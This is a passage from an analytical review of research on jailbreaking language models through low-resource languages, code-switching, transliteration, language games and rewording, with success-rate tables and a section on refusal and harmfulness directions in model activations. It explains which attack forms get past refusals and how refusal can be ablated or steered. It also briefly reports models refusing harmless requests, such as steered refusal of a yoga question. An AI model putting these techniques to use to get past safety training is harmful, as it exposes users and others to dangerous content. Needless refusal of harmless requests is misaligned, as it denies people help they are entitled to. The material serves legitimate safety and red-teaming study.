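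The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant replies, so it is higher than an ordinary attack success rate. Multiplying it by the following rate gives the share of all requests that got a harmful reply. In Igbo, GPT-4 had a harmful rate of 38% and a following rate of 72%, so about 27% of all requests got a harmful reply.

In nine high-resource languages, GPT-4's harmful rate was at most 2% and its following rate was at least 98%. In nine low-resource languages, the harmful rate ranged from 25% to 38% and the following rate from 65% to 82%. The paper's introduction gives the low-resource figures as 35% and 80%, but the averages in its table are 30% and 74%.

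The two effects push the attack success rate in opposite directions. A model that gets better at Igbo will follow more requests, and its attack success rate will rise unless its refusals improve too.

To see when the gaps appear, Shen and colleagues compared Llama 2 before and after Meta trained it as a chat model. The original model's harmful rate was almost the same in high-resource languages (77%) and low-resource ones (80%). The chat model's rate was about a third in high-resource languages but 57% in low-resource ones. The gap in harmfulness therefore appeared mostly during post-training, as one would expect from mismatched generalisation.

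The gap in relevance began with following rates of 33% in high-resource languages and 25% in low-resource ones, and it widened as those rates rose to 91% and 37%. Shen and colleagues suspect that both gaps ultimately come from the shortage of low-resource text in pretraining.

### What happens with newer commercial models?

Translation alone rarely jailbroke the two commercial models that Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* They sent 200 HarmBench requests in ten languages to six models. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies in five of those languages.

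| Model | English | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.0 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5 | 15.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 13.5 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 19.0 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |

The four open-weight models gave many more unsafe replies in the low-resource languages. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave unsafe replies to half of the requests in Telugu. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such pattern.

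Atil and colleagues also used the 520 AdvBench requests, so their results can be roughly compared with those from 2023. In Bengali, GPT-4 engaged with 13.3% of the requests in 2023, while GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 0.8% in the later test. People judged the earlier replies and GPT-4o judged the later ones, but the change of judge probably can't explain the whole drop.

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) also found that single translated requests were mostly ineffective. They translated MultiJail requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu and sent them to seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10% of requests in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. All seven models did best in English.

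Marx and Dunaiski kept only requests that changed especially little when translated into the other language and back, which left 47. The share of harmful replies did not differ statistically significantly between languages, but a test on so few requests could easily have missed a moderate effect.

They compare their low rates with a harmful rate of 83.49% for Kiswahili in 2023 and conclude that protection has improved. But that figure is Deng and colleagues' result with AIM added. With translation alone, the rate was 7.94%, so the comparison shows no improvement in Kiswahili. The drop for Bengali is better evidence of improvement.

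Translation still makes a difference on some newer models. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) extended JailbreakBench to seven African languages, with people correcting the machine translations. They sorted replies into jailbroken, refused and deflected. A deflected reply neither refuses nor fulfils the request, often because the model has misunderstood it. The table gives percentages for English and for the seven African languages combined.

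| Model | Jailbroken, English | Jailbroken, African | Refused, English | Refused, African | Deflected, English | Deflected, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 23.5 | 79.0 | 60.7 | 4.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 5.0 | 24.0 |

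Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers more than twice as often in the African languages as in English. The gap was much smaller on GPT-5.2, and Grok 4.3 was safer in the African languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never gave harmful answers, but it deflected 44% of the African-language requests and 22% of the English ones. It presumably understood the English requests, so deflection can be a sign of caution as well as confusion.

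The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with native speakers less often in the lower-resource languages and less widely supported scripts. This makes GPT-5.2's small difference of 3.5 points uncertain, but judging errors alone can't easily explain Claude Haiku 4.5's 19-point difference.

### Separating the language from the conversation

Marx and Dunaiski got far higher rates when they spread the harmful request over several messages. They took 55 conversations in which human testers had already jailbroken a model in English, machine-translated the testers' messages and replayed them to the seven models. Native speakers then corrected the opening message of such conversations and wrote the rest themselves, adapting to the replies. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended in harmful content.

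| Language | Replayed automatically | Led by a person | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73 | 88.05 | +15.32 |
| Afrikaans | 69.35 | 89.39 | +20.04 |
| Kiswahili | 62.34 | 63.33 | +0.99 |
| isiZulu | 49.09 | 61.74 | +12.65 |
| isiXhosa | 45.71 | 58.02 | +12.31 |

The replayed conversations worked best in English, so translation can't explain their success. They worked worst in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the models also gave more unrelated or garbled replies. The comparison favoured English because every conversation chosen had already succeeded in it. The conversations also contained different requests from those in the single-message test, so the conversational format alone doesn't explain the difference between the two tests.

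The paper is inconsistent about how much human translators helped in isiZulu. Its table shows a rise of 12.65 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 25.8%. The introduction gives 312.65%, evidently a misprint, and the conclusion gives 30.6%, which doesn't match the table either.

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. Their English results count against this, because having a person run the attack raised the success rate by 15 points without any translation, more than it did in isiZulu or isiXhosa. Better translation may have helped in those two languages, but the person's ability to adapt to the model's replies could account for the whole increase.

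The results also depended on who did the testing. Success rates for individual isiZulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%, and only one person tested Kiswahili. The human testers tried three models, while the automated averages cover all seven. A cleaner test would have translators correct every message of a fixed conversation without changing its course.

Atil and colleagues combined translation with two other kinds of jailbreak. One turns the request into a logical formula, and the other adds rules for the reply and a machine-optimised string. With the second kind, Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe replies to 99% of requests in English and 58% in Telugu, although plain requests had worked better in Telugu than in English. Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow such complicated prompts better in languages they handle well.

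The commercial models did not fit this pattern. The same jailbreak got unsafe replies from GPT-4o for 15% of requests in English but 82% in Bengali. Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe replies to none of the requests in English, 45% in Chinese and 47.5% in Swahili. A model can therefore refuse plain requests about equally well in every language and still be less protected outside English when an attacker adds a jailbreak. The Chinese result shows that this weakness isn't limited to low-resource languages.

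### When a small model doesn't understand the request

Small open-weight models have the largest gaps in refusal rates between languages. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) sent four models each of 100 harmful requests in both English and Somali, with an English system prompt that told them to be helpful, harmless and honest.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Complied, English | Complied, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
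|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |

Refusal rates ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 in English, but only from 0.05 to 0.60 in Somali. Yet only Gemma and Llama complied more often in Somali, and Aya complied less often. Unclear replies, such as text in the wrong language or repeated phrases, replaced most of the lost refusals. Of the 30 replies counted as compliance in the Somali tests, only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, all from Gemma.

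Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless requests in Somali. Gemma gave helpful replies to 32% of them, and the other three models to 2% or less. Gemma was therefore the best of the four at Somali. It was also the most likely to refuse harmful requests in Somali and the only one that gave coherent harmful answers.

Dahir translated the requests and was the only person who checked the judge's labels. Three of the models ran in a compressed form, which may have damaged their Somali more than their English. Neither problem is likely to explain gaps of 40 to 93 points.

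If every reply other than a refusal counted as a success, the jailbreak success rate against Llama in Somali would be 93% instead of 12%. This matters for Minionese because Ifebi and colleagues used that rule. They sorted its 18 languages into four tiers, from English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French at the top to Yoruba, Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Guarani and Javanese at the bottom. They applied four changes to each request, including plain machine translation, and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

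With plain translation, the average jailbreak success rate on Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 8% in the top language tier to nearly 80% in the bottom one, with 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. The bottom-tier average was about 55% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 35% on Aya Expanse 8B. A language's tier did not fully predict the success rate. Swahili, in the third tier, reached 96% on Qwen and 95% on Aya.

Another of the four changes translated each request into the target language, back into English and then into the target language again. This raised the success rate for Korean on Aya from 14% to 51%, and for Hindi on Llama from 15% to 48%. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the extra steps produce wording that hides the harm better. But each step can change the meaning, so some of these requests may have become less harmful.

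Success rates near 100% can partly reflect models' failure to understand the requests. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, had two native speakers of each language rate the replies of six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to 400 requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The raters recorded separately whether a reply was harmful and whether the model had understood the request. Refusal rates were as high as 69% in English but fell as low as 0% in Yoruba, mainly because the models did not understand the Yoruba requests. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, understood only 28% of them.

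*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that use tools. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. Their average rate of harmful replies also fell, from 64.3% to 52.7%. In every language tested, the harmless replies from larger and commercial models were usually real refusals.

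These results suggest that harmful answers are most likely in languages that a model can use fairly well but in which its training included few refusals. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 54% of Atil and colleagues' requests in Bengali but complied with only 12% of Dahir's requests in Somali, a language it could barely write. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern with requests encoded in Base64, which worked on GPT-4 but hardly at all on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

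### Why ordinary speakers get weaker protection

A Swahili speaker who asks a chatbot a question in Swahili sends the same kind of prompt as an attacker who uses a translation tool, but is only using an everyday language and isn't trying to get around the model's safeguards. Deng and colleagues call this the unintentional scenario and used plain translations to try to measure it.

Most of the examples used to train models to refuse are in English, and this training carries over only partly to other languages. Developers may not notice the gap, because they also do most of their safety testing in English.

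Refusals often protect the person asking. Deng and colleagues give the example of a question about hiding self-harm, which GPT-3.5 Turbo handled safely in English and Chinese but tended to answer unsafely in Thai and Swahili. An attacker can pick whichever language works best and return to English if the answers are poor, but a person who speaks only Swahili can't switch languages.

Translated benchmarks can also miss requests that matter locally. Anyanwu and colleagues therefore wrote 228 of their 400 requests for Nigeria, on subjects such as election rumours and ethnic stereotypes. In Nigerian Pidgin, 44% of the requests about stereotypes and discrimination succeeded, more than in any other category.

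Akinode and colleagues got the fewest refusals with requests adapted to African settings. The adaptation added local names and details, so language alone doesn't explain the result. *LSR* (2026) used requests worded as a native speaker might word them, and the refusal rate fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. But according to Anyanwu and colleagues, that study covered only one model and did not check whether the model understood the requests.

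Models may also refuse harmless requests in these languages. In Dahir's test, Aya 23 8B refused 34% of the harmless Somali requests but only 5% of the harmful ones.

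## What happens when languages, scripts or spellings are mixed?

Models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the text mixes languages or uses an unusual script. But small models often misinterpret these requests, and many of the replies they give instead of refusing are off-topic rather than harmful. Larger models can understand more of these texts, which can make an attack more effective or help the model recognise it.

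The table shows three changes of this kind.

| Form | The request |
|---|---|
| Plain command | Tell me how to bake a loaf of bread. |
| Code-switching, English and German | Tell me how to backen ein Laib von Brot. |
| Transliteration, Hindi in Latin letters | Mujhe bread banane ka tarika bataiye. |
| Translationese, French | Expliquez-moi comment cuisiner un pain. |

Translationese is text that shows the effects of repeated machine translation. For example, a program might translate "bake" into French as *cuire*, the usual verb, translate that back into English as "cook", and then translate "cook" as *cuisiner*, which French speakers don't use for bread.

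### The Minionese results

Ifebi and colleagues tested all three changes in their Minionese benchmark. For code-switching, they translated only the words that made a request harmful, one by one, and left the rest in English. The German example above follows the same method, which is why its grammar is wrong. For transliteration, they wrote Romance languages such as French mostly in Cyrillic letters and all other languages in Latin letters.

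The table compares some of the success rates, in per cent, with those for plain translation.

| Language and model | Plain translation | Change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | Transliteration | 99 |
| Korean, Aya Expanse 8B | 14 | Transliteration | 98 |
| Yoruba, Qwen 2.5 7B | 75 | Transliteration | 0 |
| Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | Code-switching | 82 |
| Zulu, Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | Code-switching | 85 |

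Transliteration also reached a success rate of 97% for Chinese on Llama and 84% for Arabic on Aya. For French and Scottish Gaelic, which normally use Latin letters, the rate fell to 0%. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on a language's script, not on how much training text it has. Russian, which isn't normally written in Latin letters, is an exception, because its romanised version had a lower success rate than English on Qwen.

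Code-switching had a moderate to high success rate in all four language tiers. In the lowest tier, it succeeded on 62% of requests in both Yoruba and Zulu on Aya. For Guarani, the rate was 42% on Aya and 46% on Llama. The paper describes code-switching as the strongest attack in this tier on all three models. This is consistent with the Aya results, where plain translation averaged about 35%, but on Llama, plain Yoruba and Zulu requests succeeded more often than the mixed versions.

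Translationese had its clearest effect in the middle tiers, including Korean and Hindi. In the paper's French example, the second round of translation only dropped a preposition, so the Korean and Hindi texts presumably changed more.

### Do the rates show safety or confusion?

As with plain translation, misread requests can raise the Minionese success rates, because any coherent reply other than a refusal counts as a success. Ordinary confusion can't explain a rate near zero, which means that the judge found a refusal in almost every reply.

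That still doesn't show that the model recognised the harm. It may have refused because the text looked strange, or apologised for not understanding, which a judge could mistake for a refusal. The benchmark has a harmless version of every request. A high refusal rate on those versions would point to one of these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that rate.

The near-zero rates for Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic may also be errors. Both languages already use Latin letters, so romanising them should change little beyond accents and similar marks. That seems unlikely to reduce Qwen's rate for Yoruba from 75% to 0%. The paper also states that, on Qwen, romanised Yoruba was 38 points below English and romanised Russian was 48 points below. If romanised Yoruba was at 0%, English was at 38%, so romanised Russian could not have been 48 points lower.

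The high rates need to be checked in a different way, by reading what the models wrote. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) sent 200 AdvBench requests in each of six written forms to ten open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Three of the forms were ordinary Arabic, Hindi and English. The others were Arabizi, an informal way of typing Arabic in Latin letters and digits; ITRANS, a fixed system for writing Hindi with a standard keyboard; and leetspeak, which replaces some English letters with digits. The table gives the average share of each kind of reply, rounded to whole percentages.

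| Written form | Refused | Off topic or unusable | On topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 93 | 1 | 6 |
| Arabizi | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Hindi | 93 | 2 | 6 |
| ITRANS | 32 | 60 | 9 |
| English | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| Leetspeak | 48 | 52 | 0 |

Refusals fell sharply in all three altered forms, but the share of on-topic replies hardly rose. A second judge checked the on-topic replies for specific, usable harmful content and found it in 1.0% of all 12,000 replies. The highest rate for any model in an altered form was 4.5%.

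Llama 3.1 8B, which Minionese also tests, didn't refuse 88.5% of the Arabizi requests. Minionese's scoring rule could count nearly all of these replies as successes, but only 9.5% were on topic and none contained specific harmful content. Success rates of 97% to 99% for romanised text on small models are therefore poor evidence that the models gave harmful help.

Bin Safi cut replies off after 96 tokens, which could have hidden harmful details that came later. But in a follow-up on five of the models with a 256-token limit, the rate of specific harmful content was still at most 4.0% for every combination of model and altered form.

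The same experiment shows that a model can refuse text it can barely read. Gemma 3 1B refused 59% of the ITRANS requests but produced even a rough conversion back into Hindi script for only 22.5% of them. A high refusal rate in an unusual script may therefore reflect caution about the script itself.

### Can the models read what they fail to refuse?

Off-topic replies suggest that a model can't read the request. Bin Safi tested this with multiple-choice questions. Each model saw an altered request and four possible meanings in the ordinary script, three of them similar requests chosen as decoys. Bin Safi took the model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. The model wrote no reply, so it couldn't refuse. Each question appeared four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, because small models tend to favour certain letters.

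Qwen3 4B picked the right meaning from four Arabic options for 78.5% of the Arabizi requests, compared with 25% for guessing. Its score dropped to 56.5% when the options were in English, perhaps because it could no longer match sounds and spellings. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42% with Arabic options. Although Qwen3 4B usually picked the right meaning, it refused only 5% of Arabizi requests, compared with 94% of requests in Arabic.

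Bin Safi concludes that models can often recover the meaning but don't do so when they simply answer. However, the test makes reading easier by putting the correct meaning in front of the model. A model might pick that meaning from a list and still not understand the original text well enough to act on it.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Bin Safi asked models to rewrite a request in its ordinary script, then sent each model its own rewritten version. For requests in ITRANS, Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%. The model could convert the requests well enough to recognise the harm, but it needed to do the conversion as a separate step. Refusals rose little or not at all for Arabizi, which has no standard spelling and which the models converted less accurately.

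The results of two other studies of romanised text seem to conflict. In *BanglaShield* (2026), six models rated prompts for safety instead of answering them. They labelled 47.0% of unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in romanised Bangla, so they recognised harm less often when the script changed.

In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found that romanising text in 12 South Asian languages lowered the average jailbreak success rate on 12 models from 75.5% to 41.6%. But the prompts placed harmless Wikipedia passages inside jailbreak-style instructions. Models had to state in a fixed format whether they would comply, refuse or abstain, and a badly formatted answer counted as abstaining. Confusion could therefore make a model look safer in this study, whereas in Minionese it makes a model look less safe.

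A language's usual script can also cause difficulties. Akinode and colleagues tested seven African languages, and in six of them, models deflected fewer requests when the language was better resourced. Amharic, the only one not written in Latin letters, didn't fit this pattern. They suspect that models deflected more requests in Amharic because they split its script into many more tokens.

### Mixing languages within a request

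Models can often understand more of a mixed text, especially when some of it is in English. *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) used GPT-4o to blend the ten language versions of each of the 315 MultiJail requests into one text. These texts contained nearly eight languages on average. GPT-4o also judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request.

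| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, mixed | Understood, English | Understood, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 29.5 | 94.2 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 26.0 | 89.1 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 3.2 | 95.4 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3 | 33.6 | 97.2 | 78.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5 | 46.7 | 90.2 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1 | 43.2 | 91.1 | 70.2 |

Harmful replies roughly doubled or more on every model, even though understanding fell. The paper's abstract gives the increase over English as 46.7%, but its results show increases of 91% on GPT-4o to 150% on Claude 3 Sonnet. The success rate on Qwen is also 46.7%, so the abstract may give that rate by mistake.

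Mixing accounted for only part of the increase, since Qwen already gave harmful replies to 41% of the requests in Javanese alone. In further tests on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, the success rate rose with the number of languages and with the share of low-resource ones. Requests that mixed two languages succeeded more often than requests in one, which matters more in practice because few people write in eight languages at once. Larger versions of three open models understood the mixed requests better and gave fewer harmful replies.

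Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues studied a more natural kind of mixing in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025), combining English with one of ten other languages at a time. The other language supplied the grammar and about 60% of the text. On a general set of harmful questions, the average attack success rate rose from 9% to 68% on a Phi model with 4 billion parameters, from 18% to 72% on Mistral 7B, and from 28% to 49% on Llama 3.1 8B.

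Mixing in German, which isn't a low-resource language, produced the highest rate on the Phi model, 84%, up from 8% in English. But Banerjee and colleagues didn't test the questions entirely in the other language, so their results don't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of leaving English. They also relied on GPT-4o alone to judge the replies. Mixing doesn't always raise the share of unsafe answers, since English-Chinese mixtures didn't do so on all five models that Zhou, Yao and colleagues tested.

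In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) checked whether replies still addressed the request. They wrote 460 harmful prompts as hypothetical scenarios in English, then as Hindi-English mixtures in Latin letters, and then with sensitive words misspelled as they sound, as "design" might become "dezain". The last column of the table gives the share of non-refusals that were relevant.

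| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, mixed | Harmful, mixed and misspelled | Relevant, mixed and misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 24 | 50 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 34 | 63 | 95 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24 | 65 | 55 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 74 | 68 | 74 |

On GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, each change raised the success rate, and almost all the replies that weren't refusals stayed on topic, so confusion can't explain the increase. On Gemma and Mistral, the misspellings made replies less relevant, and the replies were harmful slightly less often.

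These results are compatible with Bin Safi's. Many people type Hindi-English mixtures, and the remaining English words help show what the request is about. ITRANS is more technical. Most Hindi speakers would type *banane ka tarika* for "way of making", but ITRANS has *banAne kA tarIkA*. A small model could easily interpret the first spelling correctly but not the second.

### Language games and the need to decode

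Language games disguise words with a regular rule that a listener can reverse. In Pig Latin, "bake bread" becomes "akebay eadbray". These games are similar to ciphers because a reader has to know the rule, but much of each word often stays visible.

In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) rewrote two sets of harmful requests in four existing language games, including leetspeak. People judged the replies, and irrelevant ones counted as failed attacks. Success rates ranged from 10% to 26% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 43% to 82% on Llama 3.1 70B. On two commercial models from 2024, they ranged from 79% to 97% for GPT-4o and from 64% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

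The larger Llama model is probably more vulnerable because it can read more of the disguised text. A harmful answer requires the model to decode the request and then to answer it instead of refusing:

success rate = share decoded × share of decoded requests answered

Suppose the small model decodes 20% of the requests and answers 80% of those, so the attack succeeds 16% of the time. If the large model decodes 90% and answers 75% of those, the attack succeeds 67.5% of the time, even though the large model refuses a larger share of the requests it decodes. These shares are invented, but the resulting success rates nearly match the study's averages for the two models, 16% and 67%. The same reasoning would explain Wei and colleagues' results with Base64.

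Long and colleagues didn't measure decoding separately, so the explanation remains an inference. Their prompts also told models to reply in the game and never to refuse, and the 70B model may have followed these instructions better. The researchers didn't test the plain requests with the same instructions, so the study doesn't show how much of the success came from the spelling.

The trend with size has exceptions. Qwen 2.5 14B had lower success rates than the 7B version in most of the tests. Leetspeak was the least successful of the four games on the largest Llama and Qwen models, perhaps because it is common online and these models could recognise the harm as well as read the words. In Bin Safi's tests, the two models that engaged most with leetspeak requests, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 9B, refused 88% and 89% of them. This kind of attack works only if the model can decode the request, but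 a model that decodes it easily may also be better able to refuse it.

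## Why does wording affect whether a model refuses?

In open models whose internals researchers have examined, refusal depends largely on how strongly the model's activations point in one direction. Harmful content and a familiar form of request both strengthen this signal, and rewording the request can weaken it enough that the model answers. In languages that a model handles poorly, it may also fail to detect the harm. Most of the evidence on wording and language comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

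### The refusal direction

When a model reads a prompt, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list at every layer. Researchers treat each activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for the direction along which refused requests differ most consistently from answered ones.

They choose a layer and a token position near the end of the prompt and record the activation h(x) for each prompt x. They average the activations separately for refused and answered requests, and subtract one average from the other:

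r = average h(x) for refused requests − average h(x) for answered requests

Dividing r by its length gives a direction of length 1:

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

The refusal signal of a new prompt is its projection onto this direction, which measures how far its activation extends that way. In the simplest model, the prompt is refused when the projection exceeds a threshold τ:

r̂ · h(x) > τ

Suppose, in a made-up example with two dimensions, that two refused requests have the activations (4, 3) and (6, 5), and two answered ones have (1, 1) and (3, −1). The averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0), so their difference r is (3, 4). Since r has length 5, r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The averages have projections of 6.2 and 1.2 onto r̂, and a threshold halfway between them would be 3.7.

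A harmful command with the activation (5, 3) has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3, or 5.4, which is above the threshold, so the model refuses it. If a rewording moves the activation to (4, 1), the projection falls to 3.2, which is below the threshold, and the model answers. The threshold is a simplification, because in a real model the projection raises or lowers the probability of refusing.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to calculate one candidate for each layer and each position after the instruction, and kept the one that controlled refusals best.

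They then tested whether the direction causes refusals or just accompanies them. When they added it to the activations for harmless instructions, the models refused those too. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction from every layer, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Machine-optimised strings also seem to work partly by suppressing this direction.

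Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, while other work, such as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), compares refused prompts with prompts that were not refused. The two methods give similar results as long as the model refuses harmful requests and answers all others. In a successful jailbreak, the model answers a harmful request, so the results can depend on which method is used.

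Describing refusal with a single direction is also an approximation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to refusals of tasks that the model can't do or that the user hasn't fully specified. Steering along any of these directions had much the same effect on refusals, which suggests that the directions share a core and differ in parts that affect how the model declines.

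### Harm without refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. They first removed the few marker tokens that chat templates add after the user's message, and found that models refused far fewer harmful requests. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms at these tokens, after the model has read the whole message.

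They therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the full prompt. At each position, harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster, and harmless requests that it answered formed another. The two positions gave different results for requests the model handled wrongly. Harmful requests that it answered lay closer to the refused harmful cluster at the end of the message, but closer to the answered harmless cluster at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that it refused showed the reverse pattern.

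The difference between a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the message, gives a harmfulness direction. On Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1, which means the two were nearly perpendicular. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions have different meanings.

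To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, models normally answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The second result is weak evidence on its own, because "No" can also express refusal and was already the answer. A harmful request is a better test, since the normal answer is "Certainly". In Zhao and colleagues' example, adding the refusal direction changed this answer to "No". If that direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

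A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that saying "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name describes what the direction does, which may mainly be to make the model produce words of refusal. Whether models also have a general concept of declining is an open question.

Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. They used machine-optimised strings, persuasion and prompt templates rather than just changing the request's form. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harm and refusal, but describes jailbreaks as suppressing both before the model starts its reply. A jailbreak can therefore succeed by weakening either the model's recognition of harm or its refusal, and rewordings need to be tested separately to see which they affect.

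### Does a model still register harm after a change of grammar?

Klerings and colleagues ran such a test by probing a model's activations. For each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens in a prompt and calculated a typical harmful and a typical harmless activation. The probe labelled a new prompt as harmful or harmless according to which of the two its activations resembled more, on average across the layers. They built the probe from 70% of the commands in their set and tested it on the remaining requests in all eight grammatical forms.

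Accuracy was around 70% for every form of request, including commands, questions and conditionals, although the attack success rate varied widely between forms. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models represented harm about equally well in every form, so the failure must come later.

The probe's accuracy of 70% is only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing, though the task is hard because the harmless requests in this set resemble the harmful ones. Gemma 2 2B answered 24 of the 100 harmful requests when they were phrased in the conditional. The average accuracy doesn't show whether the probe correctly classified those 24 as harmful. Comparing the probe's result with the model's reply for each request would help to settle this.

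Probes can also detect something other than harm. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo 1* warns that they often look accurate on familiar kinds of prompts because of superficial cues in vocabulary or structure. Klerings and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each probe on forms it was not trained on, but the rewrites kept many of the same words. A probe that relied on words such as "hack" would do equally well in all eight forms, even if the model had not understood the request.

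### Strengthening and weakening a command signal

Klerings and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B to find out what contributes to the refusal signal. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, ideally corresponds to one concept, and a language model has labeled it.

The team measured the refusal signal at layer 15 and looked for features in layers 1 to 5 that affect it. For each feature, they calculated how much the signal would rise if the feature became slightly stronger:

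effect of feature i = dᵢ · ∇R

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, R is the refusal signal, and ∇R is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise R fastest. The analysis used harmful conditional requests that the model had answered, because these were close to the boundary between answering and refusing.

They kept the 50 features per layer that had the largest effect and were more active in commands than in conditionals. They checked the difference in a separate collection of sentences, so that it wouldn't depend on harmful subjects. From these lists they picked features whose labels concerned grammar or phrasing. The most effective was feature 3347 in layer 5, labelled as responding to imperative verbs and expressions related to commands.

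Gemma 2 2B had answered 97 harmful prompts across the seven other forms. When the team strengthened feature 3347, the model refused all 97. Three randomly chosen features, added at the same strength, produced refusals in about 18% of cases on average. Experiments on two larger models gave similar results.

| Model | Harmful requests newly refused after strengthening | Harmless requests newly refused after strengthening | Harmful commands newly answered after weakening |
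|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 55% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97% | 58% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 44% | 3% |

Weakening the feature had much less effect. Gemma then gave harmful answers to only 8 of the 100 harmful commands it had previously refused. The paper reports that a further 23% of replies went along with the request but contained nothing harmful, such as an essay that turned a hateful premise into praise for older people. For most commands, the harm was enough to make Gemma refuse even without a strong command signal.

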